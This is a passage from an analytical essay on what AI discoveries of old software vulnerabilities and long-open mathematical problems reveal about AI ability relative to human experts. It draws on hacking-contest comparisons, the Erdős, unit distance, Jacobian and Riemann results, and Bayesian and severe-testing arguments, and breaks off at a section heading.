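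PentesterLab (2026) describes a small test in which Eddie Zhang tried several AI-assisted approaches on a flaw in phpIPAM, a program for managing network addresses. Nobody had published the flaw yet, so the models could not have memorized it. An autonomous tool named Strix ran for almost 12 hours without finding it, but one miss is weak evidence of what share of flaws the tool finds.

### People and AI on the same clock

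Timed contests compare people and AI more directly. In a capture-the-flag contest, teams break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find hidden text. The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions* reports on earlier contests by Palisade Research, where the leading AI agents solved tasks about as fast as the top ten human teams. The agents succeeded half the time on tasks that took the best human teams about 78 minutes.

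NeuroGrid, a larger contest in November 2025, lasted 72 hours and had 36 challenges. OODA Loop's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* counts 958 human teams and 120 AI-agent teams that attempted at least one challenge. People supervised the agents, so the contest did not test AI on its own.

Whether AI exceeded humans depends on which teams we compare. AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the human rate across the whole field and 1.69 times among the top 5 per cent of teams, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*. As the headline indicates, the best human team solved more than the best AI team.

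That last comparison favours people because there were eight times as many human teams. If human and AI teams had been equally good, with the same spread of ability, there would have been an 89 per cent chance (958 out of 1,078) that the best team was human. A human team coming first is therefore weak evidence that the best people are better than the best AI. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* nevertheless concludes that senior specialists keep an advantage on the hardest problems.

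*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed comparison. Ten professionals agreed to spend at least ten hours looking for weaknesses in a real university network of about 8,000 computers. The researchers also tested several AI scaffolds, including their own, ARTEMIS, and counted only ARTEMIS's first ten hours. Each valid finding earned points for its severity and for how difficult it was to find and exploit.

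| Participant | Valid findings | Score | Place out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 111.4 | 1 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 9 | 95.2 | 2 |
| Average of the ten professionals | 6.9 | 61.2 | – |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | 53.2 | 7 |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 | 4 | 38.6 | 11 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 | 19.4 | 15 |

The better version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals, but not the best one, who had studied the network from outside before the official start. It also found far fewer vulnerabilities than all ten together, who found 49 different ones in about ten times as many working hours. GPT-5's score ranged from 19.4 to 53.2 depending on the scaffold, so a claim that a model exceeds experts is incomplete unless it specifies the scaffold.

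In this study, no version of ARTEMIS was both better and much cheaper than a typical expert. ARTEMIS with GPT-5 cost about $18 an hour, compared with about $60 for a professional, but it scored below the average professional. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, and it had a higher rate of false alarms than the professionals. Two of its 11 reports were wrong, compared with two of their 71.

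ARTEMIS and the professionals each found flaws that the other missed. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw that let them control a Windows computer through a web page. ARTEMIS couldn't operate graphical pages well, so it reported minor problems with the same system and moved on. But it found a flaw in an old server that no professional found. The professionals gave up on that server because their browsers wouldn't load its page, which used outdated encryption. ARTEMIS worked from the command line and could get around the block.

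All ten professionals missed the flaw on that server, but this doesn't show that they were unable to find it, since any of them could presumably have reached it with a command-line tool. The same caution applies to ARTEMIS. When the researchers gave it hints about four vulnerabilities it had missed, it found each of them at least once. Lin and colleagues conclude that its main difficulty was recognising what to look for, not carrying out the attack.

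In the security company Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans*, agents also had trouble choosing where to look. Each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much when they had to search a broad set of targets instead of one at a time. They jumped between targets, while the human tester concentrated on promising signs. Wiz expects that better models or scaffolds may change this. Mozilla largely avoids the problem by assigning one file to each search.

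These contests used prepared challenges or running networks, whereas the argument from old bugs is about finding flaws in source code. Lin and colleagues also tested models from 2025. They acknowledge that real penetration tests usually last one to two weeks and that ten people are too few for firm statistical conclusions. In a more direct test, a current model and several specialists would search the same new code for the same number of hours. Adding a group of specialists who use the model would show how much people still contribute, which matters more now that so few experts work without AI.

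## Old open problems in mathematics and overlooked findings in science

When an AI model answers a mathematical question that stood open for 80 years, people also conclude that the model is better than human experts. Mathematics is a useful comparison because we often know who tried to answer a question and roughly how hard they tried, whereas we seldom know who checked a line of code or how carefully. Mathematicians publish their questions, return to them in lectures and papers, and sometimes offer prizes for the answers.

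### How long conjectures stay open

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians have proposed but not yet proved or disproved. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, took 144 of them from a Wikipedia list and looked up when each was stated and when, if ever, it was settled. By January 2012, mathematicians had settled 60, and 84 were still open. The simplest model that fits these dates has a constant hazard rate, as in the bug studies, but of only about 1 per cent a year, so a conjecture takes about 100 years on average to settle. Other curves fit about as well, so the figure is only a best guess.

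Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a page from the research group AI Impacts, used a similar list updated in 2020. Half the conjectures were still open after 117 years, which corresponds to an average wait of about 169 years.

The table applies both estimates to three conjectures that AI settled or helped settle in 2026, and to the age of the OpenBSD flaw.

| | Years open | Share of conjectures lasting longer (Hisano and Sornette) | Share lasting longer (Bergal) |
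|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD flaw, if it were a conjecture | 27 | 76% | 85% |
| Unit distance conjecture | 80 | 45% | 62% |
| Jacobian conjecture | 87 | 42% | 60% |
| Riemann hypothesis | 167 | 19% | 37% |

Well-known conjectures commonly stay open for 80 years, but at the average hazard rate only about one vulnerability in 700 would go undiscovered for 27. The rarity of a problem's age is a poor measure of the achievement of solving it, because by that measure finding the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw would be a far greater feat than proving the Riemann hypothesis.

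These lists have one advantage over the bug studies, which is that they include conjectures that are still open, while the bug studies can only include bugs that someone has found. But the lists leave out most of the easy questions. Hisano and Sornette suspect that many conjectures settled within a few years or decades are missing, since a conjecture becomes famous partly by resisting attempts to prove it. The amount of work done on a question each year also varies. The number of new conjectures on their list tripled about every 55 years, roughly in step with the world's population, so a question open from 1950 to 2000 probably had many more people working on it than one open from 1850 to 1900.

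### Problems that somebody had already solved

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed more than a thousand problems across his papers and letters. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website and marks each one, roughly speaking, as open or solved. At the end of October 2025 the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them as open.

That month, confusion over the word "open" led to an embarrassing mistake. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI posted on 12 October that the company's GPT-5 Pro had "solved" problem 339 by noticing that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. His colleague Mark Sellke then reported that GPT-5 had found existing solutions to ten problems that the site listed as open. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, went on to claim that the model had found solutions to ten "previously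 unsolved" problems. The Decoder reports that Weil described them as open for decades and later deleted the post.

Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation". In remarks quoted by Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025), he explained that "open" on his site meant only that he personally did not know of a paper that solved the problem. Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney similarly write in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that, in practice, the label meant at least one professional mathematician had searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one. The label did not show how many people had tried to prove the result.

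Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, a Bloomberg column, dismissed the episode as a model scraping answers off the internet. That undervalues what GPT-5 did, because a solution can be hard to find when it is in an old paper that uses different terms and never mentions Erdős. The person who knew these problems best had missed the solutions to ten of them. The episode is good evidence that the model could search more literature than a person can, but no evidence that it could prove what mathematicians could not.

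An answer can also be public in a place where researchers are unlikely to look. In January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) points out that one of them, problem 397, had already appeared in 2012 as an exam question in the contest that selects China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. The examiners expected secondary-school students to solve it within hours. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a carefully compiled collection of research problems for testing AI, also had to remove a problem after a second review found the answer in the literature.

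### Problems that few people had tried

In a study published in early 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind ran a system based on the company's Gemini model on 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's site listed as open. The system wrote proposed solutions and discarded those it marked as wrong, and specialists examined the rest. Of 200 proposals that the specialists could clearly grade, 137 had fundamental errors. Another 50 correctly solved a misread version of the problem, often a trivial one.

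That left 13. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the system had found an existing solution in eight of these cases, and that the other five solutions seemed to be new. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, written in November, credits the system with solving four open problems. By either count, it solved fewer than one in a hundred of the problems it tried.

*From Solvers to Research* warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 mix new proofs with literature searches and nobody had checked that all 700 problems were open. Five out of 700 isn't a good measure of the system's ability either, since some of the problems are extremely hard and others may be false as stated. But reporting the five successes without the 700 attempts would be misleading. The DeepMind researchers concluded that the problems they solved had stayed open because they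 were obscure rather than difficult.

Some problems are open because they are obscure, and too few people have seriously tried to solve them for anyone to know how hard they are. An expert might solve one in an afternoon, or everyone might fail for a century. Other problems are open because they are difficult, and many people with the right training have tried for a long time and failed. Both kinds can be equally old, and a website that marks them both "open" doesn't distinguish them.

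Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that AI models are very good at searching long lists of problems for "low-hanging fruit", work that people find tedious and thankless. He said the successes were scattered "among a big sea of unreported failures". His co-author Javier Gómez-Serrano said of an earlier AI project that an expert could probably have obtained any one of its results in a few months. The team obtained comparable results in a day or two, in many fields where its members were not experts. This is evidence that AI can work faster and on a wider range of problems than people, but it does not show that AI can solve problems that people cannot.

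### The unit distance conjecture

Suppose you place many points on a large sheet of paper. How many pairs can lie exactly one unit apart? In a square grid with a spacing of one unit, each point has four neighbours at that distance. Every pair contains two points, so there are about two pairs per point. If the spacing is a fifth of a unit instead, each point has twelve neighbours one unit, or five steps, away. Four lie straight along the grid, and the other eight lie three steps in one direction and four in the other, which is also a distance of five steps by Pythagoras's theorem. The finer grid therefore gives about six pairs per point.

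Erdős showed in 1946 that larger grids with well-chosen spacings push this number up for ever, though extremely slowly. He conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. In symbols, the largest possible number of pairs for n points would be

n^(1 + o(1)),

where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks towards zero as n grows.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing arrangements with at least n^(1 + ε) pairs, where ε is a fixed positive number. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, present a simplified proof in which ε is about 6 × 10^−38. A gain that small makes no visible difference for any number of points anyone could draw, but the conjecture ruled out a fixed gain of any size.

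The grid corresponds to a simple number system made of whole numbers combined with the square root of −1. The model replaced this system with a sequence of larger and larger number systems, in which many more pairs of points lie exactly one unit apart. It then used known theorems from algebraic number theory to show that suitable systems exist.

Capable people had certainly looked at this problem. Noga Alon, a leading expert in the field, thinks every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. Erdős offered $300 for a solution in 1982 and later raised the prize to $500. On 16 April 2026, Bloom included it in a list of the ten best Erdős problems, which he published partly to correct the impression that all Erdős problems were trivialities nobody had tried. The model solved it about a month later. Tim Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics,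 writes that he would have recommended the result to a top journal without hesitation, and that no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard.

However, most of the effort had gone into proving the conjecture. Gowers had thought about the problem a little, and it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. Bloom lists four things that a good mathematician would have had to do to find the counterexample:

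1. spend significant time on the problem
2. seriously try to disprove it, although Erdős believed it
3. explore generalisations of his grid to other number systems
4. know enough of a distant branch of number theory to see that existing theorems would finish the job.

Suppose that 1,000 mathematicians met the first condition, and that one in ten of those who met each condition also met the next. Then 100 would have tried to disprove the conjecture, ten would have explored other number systems, and one would have known the right theorems. The real fractions are unknown, and the conditions are not independent, since somebody who knows the theorems is more likely to explore other number systems. But the example shows how a thousand experts can work on a problem while hardly any try the approach that succeeds. Similarly, hundreds of people may have edited a file without any of them checking how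 its code compares sequence numbers.

Gowers was relieved that the model had found a counterexample instead of a proof, because he could more easily imagine a computer reaching a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He suggests measuring the difficulty of a result by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert work it out. For this counterexample, the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the grid, and to use a sequence of larger number systems. He thinks the series would be fairly short, and much shorter than for the proof that settled a related Erdős problem on distances. The same measure could apply to bugs. For the OpenBSD flaw, the hint "consider what happens when these numbers wrap around" might be almost enough, and Fort's tests of small models included a hint of that kind.

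The model could draw on a wide range of mathematics and keep working on an unpromising idea, which are both real advantages. Alon judges that it did "what lots of excellent human researchers tried and failed to do". His judgement is well supported for this problem, even if few of those researchers had tried this approach.

### A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. According to the conjecture, if such a map never sends two different nearby inputs to the same output, then it never sends any two different inputs to the same output, and another polynomial map reverses it.

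On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map in three variables that breaks this rule. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it with proof software on the same day. They record that another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had prompted the question and that the AI model Claude Fable had done work leading to the map. If u stands for 1 + xy, the map turns x, y and z into

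u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy),
y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),
2x − 3x²y − x³z.

Anyone can check by hand that the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all produce (−1/4, 0, 0). A slightly longer calculation shows that nearby inputs never produce the same output.

The map is easy to check but hard to find by brute force. Tao explains why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. The condition on nearby inputs holds only if a certain expression calculated from the map is constant. For a map of this size, that expression could have up to 1,329 terms that vary, and all of them must cancel. This gives up to 1,329 equations but only 360 unknowns, because the map consists of three polynomials with 120 adjustable coefficients each. A blind search would therefore almost certainly fail, so luck is a much weaker explanation here than it is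 for a bug found in one of a thousand runs.

The example became easier to understand once mathematicians had studied it. It is based on multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. Most cubics are the product of three different linear factors, any of which can serve as the linear polynomial, so three inputs give the same output. Tao could follow the rest with fairly elementary methods, though he has no completely satisfactory explanation for one "miracle" in the construction.

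This problem had also received much attention. Aragon, in *One Tiny Map*, describes 87 years of partial results, failed proofs and retractions, and notes that the mathematician Steve Smale put it on his list of problems for the twenty-first century. But *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* adds that experts mostly care about the two-variable case, which is still open. The failed proofs also show that many people were trying to prove the conjecture rather than refute it. So competent people had probably searched less for a three-variable counterexample than the conjecture's fame suggests, though surely much more than they had searched for bugs in most operating system files.

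### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis in 1859. It states where a certain function equals zero, which controls how evenly the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. David Hilbert included it in his list of problems for the twentieth century, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, instead of a conventional paper. *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that the next day, independent mathematicians who had run several proof-checkers on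 the proof declared their "full confidence" that it was correct.

Howlett (2026), in *Why no one is trying to solve math's greatest mystery*, reported in May that hardly anyone was working on the Riemann hypothesis. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford and another Fields medallist, told Howlett that he had no good idea of how to get started. This neglect is evidence of difficulty, because experts badly wanted the answer and could see no way to reach it, whereas they left the EPICS software alone because they had other priorities.

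The choice of problem is also less suspicious than in most AI success stories. When a company announces that its model has settled an old question, it may have tried many others, and this one may have happened to suit AI. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that this doubt was reasonable about earlier results but not about this one, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a test of advanced AI. A week earlier, forecasts had still pointed to a proof in 2035. The hypothesis is one of the seven Millennium problems, and Williams reports that expert forecasters had given only a 10 per cent chance that any further one would be solved by the end of the year.

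An expert and a model produced the proof together, so it does not show what the model could have done alone. By his own account, Alpöge planned to combine two ideas from a simpler setting and guided Claude to the right place to apply them. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The work also built on an OpenAI result from 6 October, about six weeks before the proof was complete.

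We don't know how much effort the model needed either. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) notes that Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power he used. Howlett's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* had reported in August that Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but made significant progress on a related problem, so the successful attempt was not the first. But greater effort would weaken the evidence less here than for the OpenBSD flaw, because mathematicians had worked on the Riemann hypothesis, on and off, for 167 years, whereas nobody has paid an expert 20,000 dollars to look for that flaw.

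### What these results show about ability

The three famous conjectures are much stronger evidence of a model's ability than any old bug. Thousands of mathematicians knew the exact question and wanted the answer, while most people who read OpenBSD's SACK code had no particular reason to ask whether an attacker could crash it. Anyone who had settled one of the conjectures would also have published the result at once, whereas someone may have found an old bug years ago and sold it.

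For the unit distance conjecture, the evidence supports the claim that the model, with no human help once it had the problem, did better than all experts together on one well-known question. The evidence from the Riemann hypothesis comes closest to supporting the strongest sense of "exceeds", that AI can find what no expert could find even with ample time. But that evidence is for a mathematician working with a model, and even then "could" is slightly too strong, because an expert may be able to prove the hypothesis without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 940-page draft of a different proof without AI assistance, though he considers it far from ready.

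Gowers says that GPT-5.6 Pro twice solved a problem at its first attempt after he had spent considerable time on it, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. This is a smaller piece of evidence, but it compares effort more directly, because we know that a very capable person was trying to solve the same problem and that the model did not need a thousand runs. It counts even if neither problem was old or famous. However, people remember and repeat such stories more readily than a model's failures.

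### Two computer programs and a hobbyist

Older cases show how little a solved problem can reveal about general ability. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that a fifth power can never be the sum of fewer than five other fifth powers (of positive whole numbers). In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin published a counterexample that a computer had found by direct search:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

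Euler's conjecture had lasted 197 years, longer than the Riemann hypothesis has been open. There are only about 18 million ways to choose four numbers smaller than 144. A person checking one combination every minute without a break would need about 35 years, while a computer can check them all quickly. Although the computer was far better than Euler at arithmetic, nobody concluded that it was a better mathematician.

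The Robbins conjecture is harder to set aside than Euler's, which took only a lot of arithmetic to settle. In 1933 Herbert Robbins asked whether three short equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the mathematics of "and", "or" and "not". Neither Robbins nor the logician Alfred Tarski and his students could prove that they are. In 1996 a program called EQP, written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory, found a proof after about eight days of computing. The program combined equations to produce new ones until it reached one that completed the proof.

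This problem satisfies most of the premises in the argument from old bugs. It was open for 63 years, excellent mathematicians had tried and failed to solve it, and EQP, the program that solved it, had no published proof to remember. But EQP could do almost nothing except manipulate equations. It could not have found the unit distance counterexample or read a paper. Its success was genuine, but it does not show that EQP had the whole range of a mathematician's skill.

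The case for the models of 2026 is stronger because they have succeeded in very different fields. Claude models contributed to both the Jacobian counterexample, in algebraic geometry, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, in number theory. On 1 August OpenAI released machine-checked results from its Astra model on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and in October it released another 706 significant results at once. A narrow program that happened to suit one problem would not succeed so widely. Still, mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking, and a list of solved problems does not measure that ability.

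People can also solve a famous problem without being better than the experts. For decades mathematicians had wondered whether a single shape could cover an infinite floor without gaps but never in a repeating pattern. In November 2022 David Smith, a retired print technician in England who enjoyed experimenting with shapes, found a thirteen-sided tile, now known as the hat, that seemed to do this. He used a puzzle program and pieces cut from card. He then worked with three researchers, who helped prove that the tile had this property.

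Smith's discovery of the hat, which professional mathematicians had missed, suggests that he had patience, a good eye and a large collection of shapes to try, and that many amateurs who spent just as long found nothing. The popular argument would rank him above all of those mathematicians, which is a less sensible conclusion. He is a useful comparison for a model because both can succeed at something experts missed while depending on experts for other parts of the work.

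### Findings in desert photographs and old journals

Discoveries in science, too, may take a long time mainly because the search is tedious. The Nazca people of southern Peru made huge drawings on the desert floor about 2,000 years ago. Archaeologists took nearly a century to find 430 figures of animals, people and objects. In 2024 a team led by Masato Sakai of Yamagata University, working with IBM, announced 303 more, which it had confirmed in six months of fieldwork with the help of AI.

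The team trained an image-recognition model on the known figures and applied it to aerial photographs of the whole plateau, which covers more than 600 square kilometres. The model flagged 47,410 places. Archaeologists reviewed these and judged 1,309 promising, or about one in 36. They then visited some of those sites on foot and with drones. Of the 303 figures they confirmed, the model had individually flagged 178. Others turned up near places it had flagged or during the fieldwork.

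The archaeologists rejected about 97 per cent of the model's suggestions before doing any fieldwork. They were better than the model at judging whether a patch of stones was a drawing. The model was useful because it could look at every patch, and because checking 36 photographs for each promising site was much quicker than examining the entire plateau. Most of the new figures were small and faint, typically about nine metres across, while the famous ones are often ten times that size. They had stayed hidden because it was impractical to search the whole plateau that closely. The AI-assisted searches of neglected code seem to work in much the same way.

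Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, described a different way for a finding to stay hidden, which he named "undiscovered public knowledge" in 1986. Some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less thick and less likely to clot. Others reported that patients with Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers turn cold and white, tend to have unusually thick blood. The two groups of researchers did not cite each other. Swanson put their results together and suggested that fish oil might help these patients. A small clinical trial published in 1989 found that it helped some of them.

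Swanson was not a doctor, and any specialist who had read both sets of papers could have made the connection, but nobody had read both. MIT's repair of the code it shared with FreeBSD was similarly public for nearly nineteen years, and Calif's discovery in PHP began with Esser's old work. A model that has read papers from both fields, or the repair histories of both programs, has a large advantage in making such connections. The advantage comes from breadth, and Swanson showed that a person with a library and a good method can have some of it too.

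### From theorems to lines of code

A vulnerability resembles a counterexample. Programmers generally believe that their code is safe, just as Erdős believed his conjecture, and one bad input can prove them wrong. Gowers's point about counterexamples therefore applies to bugs. A searcher can find one by patiently trying unlikely ideas, without deep new theory, and others can then check it quickly. Proving that a large, complicated program contains no vulnerabilities would be the closest equivalent in security to proving the Riemann hypothesis.

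The warnings about lists also apply to bug searches. A team that searches 700 programs, like one that tries 700 Erdős problems, will have a few successes to announce and many failures it may not mention. An "undiscovered" bug, like an "open" problem, may already have been described elsewhere.

What does not carry over is the record of attention. A theorem's fame is public, while a line of code's readership is not. The record matters because failures tell us something only if we can count them. Suppose N people make serious, independent attempts at something and all fail. For large N, we can then be fairly confident that the chance of success per attempt was below about

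3 / N,

because if it were higher, such a run of failures would happen less than 5 per cent of the time. After 300 failed attempts, the limit is 1 per cent. If only three people tried, it is 63 per cent, so the task might still be one that most experts would manage.

N is clearly large for a famous conjecture, but we should count only attempts that could have led to the answer. If 300 people tried to prove the unit distance conjecture and three tried to refute it, N is only three for finding a counterexample, and the limit goes back up to 63 per cent. Mathematicians, like auditors, probably share blind spots, so their attempts are less independent than the formula assumes. For the OpenBSD flaw, N could be three or even zero, no matter how often developers had revised the file.

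Software projects could keep a better record of each file's audits by publishing the date, the hours spent, the kinds of error the auditor looked for and the parts they skipped. OpenBSD's auditors already work through the code file by file, so this would add little to their work. If a model later found a flaw in one of those files, anyone could count how many people had searched for that kind of error and missed it.

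## How far one find, or many, should move belief

A long record of failures shows that a bug was hard for the people who failed to find it. To judge the searcher who then finds it, we also need to know how likely that success was without superior skill. We can work this out using the earlier example of a program with 1,000 bugs, about 366 of which remain after 100 audits. Suppose a new searcher is either ordinary or exceptional. In one audit, an ordinary searcher has a 1 per cent chance of finding each remaining bug, the same as each earlier auditor, while an exceptional searcher has a 10 per cent chance.

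### One find and thirty-five finds

An ordinary searcher has a 0.99^366, or about 2.5 per cent, chance of missing all 366 bugs, and so finds at least one 97 per cent of the time. An exceptional searcher is almost certain to find one. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1/0.97, or 1.03. If we thought ordinary and exceptional skill equally likely beforehand, hearing that the searcher had found an old bug should raise our confidence in exceptional skill from 50 to less than 51 per cent.

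The calculation should use the chance of finding at least one bug, because nobody knew about this bug beforehand and any of the other 365 would have made an equally good headline. The chance of finding one particular bug is 1 per cent for the ordinary searcher and 10 per cent for the exceptional one, which would give a ratio of 10 and a confidence of 91 per cent. Those figures would be correct if somebody had chosen the bug in advance and asked whether the searcher would find it.

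Now suppose that the searcher finds 35 bugs with one audit's worth of effort. We would expect 3.7 from an ordinary searcher and 36.6 from an exceptional one. Each bug found multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.10/0.01, or 10, and each bug missed multiplies it by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. With 35 found and 331 missed, the ratio is

10^35 × 0.909^331 ≈ 2 × 10^21.

Even someone who had given exceptional skill a one-in-a-million chance should now think it far more likely than ordinary skill. The ratio passes 1 at 15 finds. If a searcher completes an audit and finds exactly one bug, that is strong evidence that the searcher is not exceptional, because an exceptional searcher would almost never find so few.

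An ordinary searcher who puts in ten audits' worth of effort has a 9.6 per cent chance of finding each bug (1 − 0.99^10) and should find 35 in total, so the same 35 finds are consistent with ordinary skill. An exceptional searcher who worked that hard should have found about 238.

| What we learn | Ordinary searcher | Exceptional searcher | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one find, one audit's effort | 97% chance | nearly 100% chance | Neither |
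| 35 finds, one audit's effort | 3.7 expected | 36.6 expected | Exceptional skill, overwhelmingly |
| 35 finds, ten audits' effort | 35 expected | 238 expected | Ordinary skill, overwhelmingly |

Without knowing how much work went into the search, we can't tell from 35 finds whether the searcher was exceptional and did one audit's work or was ordinary and did ten audits' work. That count is about equally likely in both cases (likelihood ratio 0.96).

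Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview's search of OpenBSD produced several dozen other findings and cost as much as two to five weeks of an expert's time. If an audit of OpenBSD takes about that long, the model did the work of one audit, and the number of findings is impressive, assuming most of them matter. If each run counts as an hour of work, the model did the work of several audits, and the number is less remarkable. Nobody has measured how many runs equal one audit, so we can't yet tell how impressive the result is.

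### When the bugs or the code are different

The example so far assumes that every bug is equally hard to find. If instead 500 of the 1,000 bugs are easy, with a 1.9 per cent chance of discovery per audit, and the other 500 are hard, with a 0.1 per cent chance, the average is still 1 per cent. After 100 audits, about 73 easy bugs and 452 hard ones remain, and the next ordinary auditor should find only 1.8 bugs instead of 3.7. That auditor would need about 22 audits' worth of effort, instead of ten, to find 35. Differences in difficulty therefore make a large count harder to explain by effort alone.

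The argument from age is strongest if the exceptional searcher's only advantage is finding hard bugs as easily as easy ones. In one audit, an ordinary auditor has a 36 per cent chance of finding at least one of the hard bugs, while this searcher is almost certain to. If a bug's age proves that it was hard, a single old find has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, enough to raise confidence that the searcher is exceptional from 50 to 73 per cent. But with ten audits' effort, the ordinary auditor's chance rises to 99 per cent, and the ratio falls to almost 1.

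A searcher may also have different blind spots from the people who came before. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, describe this with a difficulty function, θ(i), which is the chance that a method fails to find bug i. For two methods, A and B, the chance that both miss a randomly chosen bug is

average of θ_A × average of θ_B + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

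The covariance is positive if the same bugs are hard for both methods to find, and negative if the bugs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When people repeat the same method, it is positive unless every bug is equally hard to find. In the earlier example, where people cannot see half of the bugs, 100 audits leave 57 per cent of all the bugs unfound. If a second hundred audits were independent of the first, they would leave 57 per cent of those, or 32 per cent of the original total. In fact, 51 per cent would remain, because the second group of auditors cannot see that half of the bugs either.

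The model in that example would find about 33 of the remaining bugs with six audits' worth of effort, but it finds fewer than six in one audit. Different blind spots therefore don't by themselves explain how a model could find 35 bugs in a single audit.

Even similar AI models miss partly different vulnerabilities. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten small or cheap models on 95 published vulnerabilities that AISLE's systems had found. Four attempts by the best model found 65 of them, while one attempt by each of the top four models found 68 on average, even though the other three were weaker.

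The calculation changes most when the program has been neglected. If nobody has audited it, all 1,000 bugs remain, and one audit should find 10 if the searcher is ordinary and 100 if the searcher is exceptional. Finding 35 then favours ordinary skill by about 88,000 to one, whereas after 100 earlier audits it favoured exceptional skill by 2 × 10^21 to one. But an ordinary searcher would find 35 or more bugs less than once in a billion audits, so ordinary skill is hardly believable either. The result fits a searcher about three and a half times as good as an ordinary one, a possibility we had left out.

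### A test that a false claim would fail

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo's account of evidence addresses this kind of mistake. Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, say that a claim passes a severe test if the result agrees with the claim and the test would very probably have produced a result that agreed less well if the claim were false. In their example, a student's very high score on a difficult exam is good evidence that she has mastered the material only if a student who hadn't mastered it would hardly ever score so high.

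Finding an old bug meets the first condition, because a model that exceeds human experts should find old bugs. It fails the second, because in the program with 366 bugs left, a searcher no better than earlier auditors would find at least one 97.5 per cent of the time. One find is therefore very little evidence that the model is better. Requiring at least 35 bugs with one audit's effort is a severe test, since such a searcher would almost never find that many. With ten audits' effort, the same searcher would find that many about half the time.

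Mayo (2025) argues in *Severe Testing* that likelihood ratios are not enough, partly because they compare only the explanations somebody has thought to include. Seeing a white swan is infinitely more probable if 90 per cent of swans are white than if all swans are black, but it hardly shows that the figure is 90 per cent. The comparison for the neglected program had the same problem, because both explanations were wrong. Anyone who calculates a ratio for a model's finds should therefore include greater effort, neglected code and different blind spots among the rival explanations.

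Her other reason is that a likelihood ratio doesn't account for how the evidence was selected. If a team keeps running a model on one faulty file until it finds the flaw, any model with some chance of success will eventually find it, so the team's success doesn't test the model. Defenders of likelihood ratios answer that only the probability of the data under each explanation matters. That answer works here if the data include the number of runs. Suppose a good model has a 1 per cent chance of finding the flaw on each run and a poor one has a 0.1 per cent chance. Success on the tenth run favours the good model by about 9 to 1, whereas success on the thousandth favours the poor one by more than 800 to 1. But if the team announces only that it succeeded, the ratio is 1. For old bugs, Mayo's warning is therefore mainly a reason to demand the full record before calculating anything.

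### Only the oldest finds make the news

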